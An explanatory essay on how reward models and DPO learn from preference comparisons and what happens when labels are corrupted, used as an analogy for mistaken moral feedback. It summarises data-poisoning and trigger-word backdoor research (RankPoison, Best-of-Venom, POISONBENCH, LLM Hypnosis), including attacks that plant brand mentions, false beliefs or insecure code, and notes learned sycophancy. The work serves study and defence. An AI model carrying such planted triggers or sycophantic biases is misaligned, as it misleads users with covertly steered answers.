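# Corrupted Preference Data in Reward Models as a Test Case for Mistaken Moral Feedback

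## How preference comparisons train a model, and how they can be wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as language models that predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train them to answer questions, and much of that training uses comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Over many thousands of these choices, the assistant learns a manner and something like a set of values, including when to refuse, how bluntly to correct a user, and whether a white lie is acceptable.

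Some of those choices are mistaken. Since about 2023, researchers have studied the consequences by deliberately corrupting a known part of a set of comparisons, training on the result, and measuring what the trained system prefers and does. Some people conclude from this work that a few bad comparisons are enough to instill a preference, others that training tolerates a large share of errors, and others that the main problem is biases that many honest raters share. The experiments also bear on the harder question of what would happen if nobody tampered with the data but people's sincere moral feedback was mistaken.

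AI models now make some of the comparisons used in this training, and in mathematics or programming developers can often do without comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, describes rewards that a program gives when the answer matches or the tests pass. No program can check advice about a family quarrel, and for such "subjective user preferences that are hard to define" Google Cloud offers customers training on pairs of answers (*About preference tuning for Gemini models*). Google (2026) still listed human-preference data in its July summary of what goes into Gemini, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on human comparisons but disclose little about how they use them. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models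 is unknown.

### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user's sister lent them £300 two years ago and has never mentioned it since. The user asks whether they have to bring it up. Answer A is that the debt still stands even if she has forgotten it, with a suggested way to offer repayment in instalments. Answer B is that she would have asked if she wanted the money, so raising it now would only be awkward. A rater picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label "A is better" make up one preference comparison.

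Lambert points out that a preference label marks the chosen answer only as better than the alternative shown, and both may be poor. A label is therefore wrong when it ranks the worse answer higher, however good or bad the two are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a choice between two answers may not show how strongly the rater preferred one. Some early projects asked raters to grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each grade to a choice of one answer before training.

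Next comes the reward model, which reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the probability.

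Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each comparison it reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If A already leads by two points and the label favours A, the loss is 0.13. If someone has reversed the label, so that B counts as the winner, the loss is 2.13. The strength of the push on the scores equals the probability that the model currently gives to the answer marked as the loser, which is 0.12 with the correct label and 0.88 with the reversed one. A wrong label therefore pushes hardest on a pair that the model had confidently right. Correct labels on similar questions push back, and much of the dispute over tolerance is about how many of them there are.

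Researchers check a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these that the model ranks as the label does. The reward margin is the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one, usually averaged over the whole test set. The two can come apart, as in this invented test of five questions:

| Held-out question | Margin after clean training | Margin after corrupted training |
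|---|---|---|
| Repaying a forgotten debt | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Owning up to a mistake at work | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a found wallet | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Telling a friend a kind lie | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| **Average margin** | **1.0** | **0.4** |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |

Both models rank four pairs out of five correctly, so their accuracy is the same, but the average margin has fallen by more than half. The same thing happens with real data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a small reward model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at about 33%.

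### From scores to answers

A reward model writes nothing itself. The system that does the writing is the policy, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developers train it to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They don't let it chase the score freely. A reward model is an imperfect judge that, in the words of *What Broke & Why*, can be "flattered, padded, and fooled", and the further the policy moves from ordinary answers the more chances it has to exploit that. So the developers maximise

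average reward − β × (drift from the starting policy).

Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the old one and grows as the two policies diverge. The constant β sets how strongly drift is penalised. The ideal solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses in its analysis, multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting policy gives answers like A and answers like B equally often, and β is 0.5. With a reward margin of 1.0 in A's favour, the trained policy gives A 88% of the time. With a margin of 0.4, it gives A only 69% of the time. A smaller margin can therefore matter even when every ranking is still right.

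Best-of-N is a cruder way to use the same scores. Without further training, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger selection. If the policy gives answer B one time in twenty and the reward model always scores B highest, the system returns B 56% of the time with 16 draws and 96% of the time with 64. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model whose margins had all shrunk in proportion would pick the same answers. But corruption also scrambles the order. Wu drew 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let corrupted reward models choose among them, and graded the choices with a clean reward model. With half the labels reversed, selection did no better than picking at random, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew. Some researchers turn best-of-N into a training method by fine-tuning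 the policy on the winning answers and repeating the cycle.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on the ideal solution above, read backwards: if training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then the change in probability reveals the reward. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the reward equals β × log(new probability / old probability). The constant drops out when one subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

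loss = −log σ(β log[new(winner)/old(winner)] − β log[new(loser)/old(loser)]).

"New" and "old" are the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to an answer. Minimising this loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the starting policy. A wrong label therefore changes the policy directly, and there are no separate scores to inspect.

### Ways of going wrong

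The simplest corruption is the random label flip. The experimenter reverses the labels on some randomly chosen comparisons and leaves the prompts and answers unchanged. If the debt question is among them, B is now marked as better than A, but this doesn't make the label on a similar question about debts any more likely to be reversed.

In targeted flips, the experimenter chooses which labels to reverse, and may choose them to serve a goal or by how difficult the comparison is. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who flipped selected pairs so that longer answers would win and obtained a policy that wrote longer answers. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, once among the clearest pairs and once among the closest calls. In the small reward model, flips on clear pairs changed 23% of the test rankings and flips on close calls changed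 40%, not far from the 44% changed by reversing half of all labels at random. Judging by how strongly a single label affects training, one might have expected flips on clear pairs to do more damage. The result is worrying for moral questions, where close calls are common and raters are most likely to make mistakes.

Injected pairs are new comparisons added to the existing ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a policy to mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a chosen tone. They had a language model rewrite good answers to do this, then added pairs that ranked the rewrites above answers raters had rejected. Other added pairs penalised mentions in the opposite tone. They left every original label unchanged. On one of their two datasets, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 71.8% before and after the injection, because those pairs rarely involve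 the planted preference.

An attacker can also tie the corruption to a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that activates the planted behaviour. Baumgärtner and colleagues summarise work by Rando and Tramèr in which attackers added a trigger word to prompts and paired those prompts with harmful answers. The resulting model was more likely to act against its safety training when the word appeared. In the debt example, the assistant would recommend repayment unless the user's message contained the trigger word.

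Raters can share a bias even when nobody has tampered with their labels. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer answer B because it spares the user an awkward conversation. Each label correctly records what a rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model fits the 70% with a lead of 0.85 points for B, and adding more raters with the same preferences only makes that estimate more precise. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with checkable tasks. If a program that tests code rewards the wrong thing, somebody specified it badly, whereas a learned reward that favours agreeing with the user may accurately reflect the people who supplied the labels. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for long answers, for certain formatting and for sycophancy, meaning agreement with what the user believes even when it is false or unwise. Sycophancy is harder to catch than length because few developers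 think to mention it in their instructions to raters.

The amount of corruption, or dose, can be given as a share of the comparisons or as a count, and the choice affects how alarming a result sounds. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to a set of about 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, a dose of 1%. They added fewer pairs, 2,000, to a set of about 44,000, but the dose was higher, at 4.6%. In the Reddit experiment, they also put 2,000 of the planted answers among the examples that the policy learned to imitate before any reward was used, where they made up 5.1%.

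### Errors that someone can list

Mistaken moral feedback here means labels from raters who sincerely rank the morally worse answer above the better one. Researchers can learn about it by corrupting labels deliberately, because training uses only the labels, not the motives behind them. A rater who believes that the sister's silence cancels the debt and an experimenter who reverses the label on purpose produce the same entry in the data, with the same loss. If researchers know how a reward model responds to a given number and pattern of reversed labels, they know something about how it would respond to the same number and pattern of honest errors.

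The experimenter, however, keeps a list of the altered labels and can train a second model without them for comparison. Nobody can make such a list for moral feedback as a whole, because showing that people in general are wrong about debts, lying, or the treatment of animals would require a standard that doesn't itself come from people's moral judgements. How much this weakens the analogy is a separate question.

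Even for everyday errors, there is usually no list of the wrong labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by reading the data months after its release. Raters don't reliably catch errors either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. In 91% of the 200 swaps they didn't object, and some justified the choice they had never made. This suggests that asking raters to confirm their labels would be a weak safeguard, though it doesn't mean that nine labels in ten are wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

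The same participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. So in these experiments, "clean" means only that the experimenter hasn't altered the data. Wu could detect the damage in two ways, using statistical tests that go beyond accuracy. Comparing several trained models revealed it even when only 10% of labels were reversed. The other method needs a reference set known to be clean, which nobody has for moral feedback.

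## The view that a few percent of bad comparisons is enough

Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups tested how little of a preference dataset an attacker would need to control. Most groups' attacks succeeded with 1% to 10% of the data, and one group needed only 0.3%. People who think preference training is fragile rely mainly on these experiments. They add that accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, hardly changes and so gives little warning. If a few percent of deliberately bad labels can install an unwanted preference, a few percent of sincerely mistaken ones might do the same.

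In all of these studies, the corrupted comparisons favoured a single goal, such as longer answers or more mentions of a brand. Corrupted comparisons that agree with one another can teach the reward model a new preference, whereas random label flips have no common direction and so mostly add noise to what it learns.

### Flips chosen for a purpose

The first goal was to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) started from a public set of about 330,000 comparisons in which raters had marked the less harmful of two answers, and reversed 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500. They chose which labels to reverse with RankPoison, a method that looks for comparisons where the reversal makes the longer answer win with little effect on what a model learns about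 harm. They then trained a reward model on the altered set and used it to train a small policy, LLaMA-7B.

The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a policy trained on the original labels. The reward model's accuracy on the safety labels fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. The choice of labels mattered a good deal. When the researchers instead picked at random among comparisons in which the longer answer had lost, the average reached only 74 tokens and harmful answers rose to 13.7%. The method also raised the rate of exclamation marks in the answers from 1.7% to 76% when that was the goal.

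Even after the attack, the reward model did not favor longer answers. It gave the longer of two test answers the higher score 42% of the time when trained on the original labels and 50% of the time when trained on the altered ones. The flipped labels had only removed a mild bias toward shorter answers, yet the policy's answers became a third longer.

In this experiment, the attack failed when Wang and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels, and they had to flip about 3% before most answers came out longer. Above 5% the effect weakened, because they had limited their choice to a quarter of the data and were running out of suitable comparisons. They also assumed an attacker who could read the entire dataset before choosing which labels to flip, which few raters could do.

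Several of the same researchers then needed to corrupt well below 3% of the data when they targeted a single answer. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how many labels must be flipped to make a reward model rank one particular answer above the alternatives. The researchers chose a hard target, the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. On a set of about 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or around 90, was enough for that answer to beat every answer they compared it with. The same number of flips could push the best answer to the bottom. Overall accuracy barely changed, and none of the defences they tried on this dataset made much difference.

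The 0.3% figure comes from a single run, because training the language model was expensive. The dataset was also unusually easy to attack. It contains a limited range of prompts and answers, many of them identical, so an attacker can flip the labels on near-copies of the target. Suppose the 30,000 comparisons included 100 versions of the question about the sister's forgotten loan. Flipping 90 of those would corrupt 0.3% of the dataset but 90% of the comparisons about forgotten loans. The second percentage is probably more useful for moral feedback, since a mistaken view about debts mostly affects the labels on questions about debts.

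The effect carried over to the policy. Wu and colleagues picked a target answer at random, and a policy trained on clean data gave that answer less than 1% of the time. After RLHF, the policy gave it 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped.

They ran the same kind of attack on simulated robots, Atari video games and Amazon product reviews, all of which can supply comparisons for a reward model. The results varied widely, as their best attempts to promote a low-scoring target show:

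| Source of the comparisons | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Atari games | 5% | up to nearly 50% |
| Simulated hopping robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated walking robot | 10% | just over 50% |

The best way of choosing which labels to flip varied too. On the robot tasks, the most effective method calculated how each label would affect the trained reward model. On product reviews, the much simpler method of flipping the comparisons that most resembled the target did far better. Wu and colleagues conclude that testing a system against one kind of attack can make it look safer than it is. The variation also means that researchers can't apply the 0.3% figure to another dataset without repeating the experiment there.

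They give one practical reason to think that several percent of comparisons could be corrupted. Only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the public dataset their safety experiment drew on, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. Four honest annotators with the same mistaken view would have just as much influence. They suggest using more annotators and taking a majority vote on each question, which would help against four people of either kind but not against an error that most annotators make.

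### What repeated selection does

Baumgärtner and colleagues injected pairs favouring praise or criticism of a chosen subject, then tested their reward models on a comparison that never occurred in training, between each planted answer and the answer that raters had originally preferred. On the HH-RLHF data, where injected pairs made up 4.6% of the total, a clean reward model scored the planted answer higher 22% of the time and the corrupted one did so 88% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed near 72%. On the Reddit data, where injected pairs made up 1%, the rate rose less, from 65% to 90%, because even the clean model tended to score the planted answers higher.

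When the number of injected pairs in the HH-RLHF data was halved, to about 2.3% of the data, the corrupted reward model still favoured the planted answers 86% of the time. However, it had learned to reward any mention of the subject, largely without distinguishing praise from criticism. It scored answers with the wrong tone above the originals about 79% of the time, compared with about 21% when all the injected pairs were used.

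The researchers then put an 11-billion-parameter policy through three rounds of best-of-N training, with 32 answers to each prompt. They ran 24 cases, covering every combination of six subjects, two tones and two datasets. They counted a case as a success if the planted mentions kept growing and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of the 24 succeeded. In most cases the frequency doubled after a single round. Praise spread more readily than criticism. In ten of the twelve praise cases, at least 95% of answers ended up praising the subject, even when the user had asked about something else. Five of the twelve criticism cases stayed at 3% or less.

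Much of the difference depended on how often the policy mentioned the subject before selection began. The attack succeeded whenever the rate was above 5.3%. This is plausible, because the reward model can select only from what the policy writes. At a rate of 5%, a batch of 32 answers has an 81% chance of including a planted answer, but at 0.1% the chance is 3%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put planted answers among the examples the policy imitated before selection, so it was already more likely to produce them. They think corrupting the reward model alone would work mainly for content that a clean policy already produces fairly often. When they had a clean reward model choose among the corrupted policy's answers, it selected few planted ones until those made up most of what the policy wrote. They therefore recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources, so that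 one corrupted dataset can't affect both.

### The same dose in 22 models

These early experiments used only a handful of models, most of them small even for the time. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, ICML 2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. Half of the benchmark tests attacks meant to weaken a value such as helpfulness or honesty. The other half tests attacks meant to plant one of four names or topics: Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

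For the planted names, they altered 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, or about 4,800. In each one, a language model worked the name into the preferred answer, and the researchers added an ordinary short question to the end of the prompt as a trigger. After training they gave each model 8,552 test prompts with the trigger, and counted how much more often it mentioned the name than the same model trained on clean data. Some of the results, in percentage points:

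| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Phi-2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 25.2 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 86.1 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

Across the 22 models, the median average was about 21 points. Five models averaged over 50 points and six under 10. Whether 3% is "enough" therefore depends heavily on the model, and for some models also on the name. Llama-2-7B learned the Starbucks insertion almost completely and the Tesla one hardly at all. Fu and colleagues suggest that names a clean model already uses may be easier to implant, but that can't explain this case, because the clean Llama-2-7B mentioned Tesla five times in the test and Starbucks twice. Without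 the trigger, most corrupted models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. The larger Llama-2 model was affected much less than the smaller one, and Yi-1.5 was affected little at either size. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, and the results give no basis for predicting whether they would be more or less affected.

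Two further tests show that the effect depends heavily on more than the share of comparisons altered. Replacing the ordinary question with an out-of-place trigger word raised the Tesla result for Llama-3-8B from 6 points to 97, with the same 3% of comparisons altered. When Fu and colleagues planted the names in the examples that a model imitates before preference training, the average for Phi-2 rose from 4 points to 86. At least for this kind of content, it is harder to influence a model through comparisons than through those examples.

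### Reading the dose curve

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose between 0.01% and 5% and fitted an equation to the results. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B it is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla, r is the dose written as a fraction (0.03 for 3%), and log is the natural logarithm. With no corruption, f is e^(−7.41), or 0.06%. That is about five answers in 8,552, which matches what the clean model produced. At a dose of 1%, log f is 1.43 − 7.41 = −5.98, so f is 0.25%. The other doses work the same way:

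| Dose | Comparisons altered | log f | Share of answers mentioning Tesla | Mentions in 8,552 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7.41 | 0.06% | 5 |
| 0.1% | about 160 | −7.27 | 0.07% | 6 |
| 1% | about 1,600 | −5.98 | 0.25% | 22 |
| 3% | about 4,800 | −3.11 | 4.5% | 382 |
| 5% | about 8,000 | −0.24 | 79% | about 6,700 |

The frequency of mentions grows exponentially with the share of corrupted data, increasing by a factor of about 4.2 with each additional percentage point. Because mentions are rare at first, the first percentage point adds only 17 in 8,552 answers, while the step from 4% to 5% adds more than 5,000.

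The researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that "even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially impact" a model's behavior. Their equation for Tesla doesn't support this. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it predicts one extra mention in 8,552 answers, and at 1% the model doesn't mention Tesla in more than 99% of its answers. The claim holds only if 3% to 5% counts as minimal. They call the relationship "log-linear", which may add to the confusion. The logarithm applies to the frequency of mentions, so the last few bad comparisons have the largest effect. A reader could instead take the term to mean that the effect grows with the logarithm of the amount of poisoned data, in which case the first few would do the most damage.

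The equation passes 100% when about 5.2% of comparisons are corrupted, so the real curve must flatten by then. The fit for Trump in the same model is poorer, giving an impossible 189% at 3% corruption, where the measured rate was 86%. The equation for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B errs in the other direction, predicting mentions in 6.5% of answers at 3% corruption when the main experiment recorded 65%. The general shape of the curve, slow at first and then abrupt, is more trustworthy than any single prediction. It suggests to developers that a model showing no ill effects with 1% of its comparisons corrupted may still change drastically at 4%.

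### One user's votes

The attackers discussed so far could alter the dataset directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with much less power, an ordinary chatbot user who can write prompts and give answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. The user can't dictate what the model writes, but can ask a question that it sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely, then upvote a false answer. If the company later trains on its users' votes, its training data will label the false answer as good.

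In the main experiment, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with a method called KTO, which learns from votes on single responses instead of pairs. One planted claim was that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. Before training, the model chose this claim over a denial 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. With two options, 51% is about chance, so the weaker version left the model with no clear preference. For a set of false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

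The most worrying result is that 100 malicious examples mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false version of the financial headlines 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, because the ordinary votes are about other things and don't counteract them. If so, a large user base wouldn't protect a company.

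No real user cast any of the votes. The researchers created the attacker's votes themselves and took the ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback. In the main experiment, one person supplies a tenth of the training data, which would mean casting 100,000 votes on a service that trains on a million. The dilution result weakens this objection, but it comes from a dataset of about 10,000 examples. A company might also notice one account voting hundreds of times on the same odd subject. The study tested no filter of that kind, and the researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine. They did try their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time, but they didn't train it on the votes, so the result shows only that a stronger model will produce answers to vote on.

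The effect also depends on the format of the test. When the researchers asked openly what a wag is, instead of offering two options, models trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples answered as they had before, even when the attacker had supplied 40% of the data. With 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, 16% of answers repeated the falsehood. When the researchers switched from KTO to DPO, they reported a weaker effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the main result, which overstates the similarity.

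One attack did work in open-ended use at the original dose. The researchers voted for computer code that skips a routine security check, and the model then wrote such code in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it believe in a new animal, the wag. This fits the best-of-N results, where planted content spread reliably if the policy was already producing it. Bad moral advice is probably more like the insecure code than the wag. An assistant has read many excuses like the claim that a sister's silence cancels a debt, so it doesn't have to learn anything new to make one.

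## The view that preference learning tolerates many wrong labels

The attackers described so far made all their corrupted comparisons favour one goal. Random errors do much less damage. When researchers reverse labels at random, a reward model often ranks answers nearly as well as before until about a third of the labels are wrong. People who think preference learning is robust rely on these results, and a short calculation shows why to expect them.

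### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose nine raters in ten would choose answer A to the question about the sister's forgotten loan, the answer saying that the debt still stands. Call this probability p, so p = 0.9, and let e be the share of labels that an experimenter then reverses at random. A label can end up favouring A in two ways. The rater may choose A and the experimenter leave the label alone, which has probability (1 − e)p. Or the rater may choose B and the experimenter reverse the label, which has probability e(1 − p). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start their analysis from the sum of the two:

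observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

With 10% of labels reversed, the probability that a label favors A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the labels perfectly scores A above B by the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. That is log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52, compared with log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the original labels. The table also includes a closer comparison, in which only six in ten raters prefer the better answer.

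| Labels reversed | Clear case: labels for the better answer | Clear case: lead | Close call: labels for the better answer | Close call: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 48% | −0.08 |

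The better answer keeps its lead until half of the labels are wrong. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the majority of labels still favours the same response and a strong preference stays stronger than a weak one. In this idealised case, pairwise accuracy doesn't fall.

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of labels. With only a few, wrong labels can outnumber right ones by chance. At 30% flips, a majority of 11 labels on the loan question would favour repayment 87% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9% of the time. As a rough rule, the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference equally well grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that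 implies the same scaling for a training method that corrects for flips.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find this dependence for ordinary DPO and its relatives. They prove that errors can stay close to zero at flip rates approaching 50% if there is enough data and the model's internal representations already separate the two kinds of example well. They tested the effect of separation by training Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express a given attitude. Accuracy held up well for willingness to make "acausal trades", a kind of bargain between agents that cannot communicate, where the separation was 18 on their measure. It declined sooner for a desire to remove safety precautions, where the separation was 5. A model would presumably also need many more correct labels to learn a moral distinction it barely represents from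 data with the same share of errors.

### Accuracy under random errors

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They report that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. At 30%, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Models trained on two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and a collection of votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, kept at least 92%.

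These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy on HH-RLHF is 70%, about what the attack experiments found, guessing would achieve 71% of that best accuracy. The worst result, 79%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. It would mean an accuracy of 55%, a loss of about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. "Unaffected" is too strong for that case, though it fairly describes the datasets where accuracy fell less.

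Shen and colleagues also found that reversing more labels moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50% rather than past it, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy narrowed from 18 percentage points with the original labels to 9 points with 30% reversed. A developer who checked only this gap would prefer the corrupted model.

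Part of the explanation for the tolerance is that many labels are redundant. In the same study, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy that the whole dataset gave. By the rule above, a dataset with 30% random flips is worth about 16% of its size in correct labels, so a large dataset can lose that much and still have nearly enough. But HH-RLHF tolerated flips less well than the other datasets for three of the four models. Shen and colleagues suspect that it contained more errors to begin with, which would matter a great deal. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing 30% at random raises the total to 40%. (It doesn't reach 55%, because some flips correct an existing error.)

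In a more recent experiment with graded labels, *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, in which raters place each comparison on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced some of the training labels with a step chosen at random and tested the resulting model on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models.

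Replacing half of the labels with random ones makes only a quarter of all labels wrong, counting a tie as half an error, because a random label is often right. If the original label favoured one answer, three of the seven steps still favour it, three favour the other answer and one is a tie. The replacement therefore reverses about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties.

| Labels replaced | Reversed | Turned into ties | Average RewardBench score |
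|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 |

Even with three quarters of the labels replaced, the model scored far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The training set contained fewer than 9,000 comparisons, so this tolerance doesn't require an enormous dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels one step up or down the scale, which can create a tie but never reverses a preference. With every label shifted, the model scored 0.846. Scores for different shares of shifted labels ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 without a clear trend, so a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 between two runs means little. Afsharrad and colleagues tested label errors only with their own training method, which uses the grades, and a standard Bradley–Terry model might do worse.

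Developers care about the answers a reward model selects. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model both to label 300,000 comparisons and to judge the final answers, so they knew which labels were wrong. They drew noisy labels using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% disagreed with the large model's scores. They then trained much smaller reward models and used them for best-of-N selection with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

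With accurate labels, the quality of the selected answers rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The trend was similar with noisy labels, though the fit was slightly looser. More data therefore kept helping in the same way despite the noise, but this result doesn't measure how much the noise lowered quality at any given M.

√(log M) grows slowly, which may explain why wrong labels often do little harm. If a third of 300,000 labels were randomly reversed, the dataset would be about as informative as 32,000 correct labels. That is a drop of nearly 90% in the effective number of labels, but √(log M) falls by only 9%. The noise in this experiment was also relatively harmless because it mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong answer matters little.

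### What happens to the reward margin

Accuracy can hide the shrinking leads in the first table, as it did in Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random. Wu used five random seeds for the smaller model and three for the larger, and always tested on the same 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

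The smaller model's accuracy barely changed at 10% flips, but it fell by 2.5 percentage points at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it was no better than chance. The margins halved well before 50%, at 16.3% flips in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one, according to S-shaped curves that Wu fitted to the results. In the idealised calculation, the margin for a preference shared by nine in ten raters halves at about 19% flips, and no preference needs more than 25% for its margin to halve. The smaller model's margin therefore shrank roughly as expected, while the larger model's shrank more slowly. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but these two also differ in architecture and training settings.

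A model's accuracy can hold steady while the pairs it ranks correctly change. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy barely moved, but 11% of its test rankings differed from the clean model's. About 6% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes probably came from retraining, not the flips. With 50% of the labels flipped, the model lost the original preferences without learning the opposite ones. The share of pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

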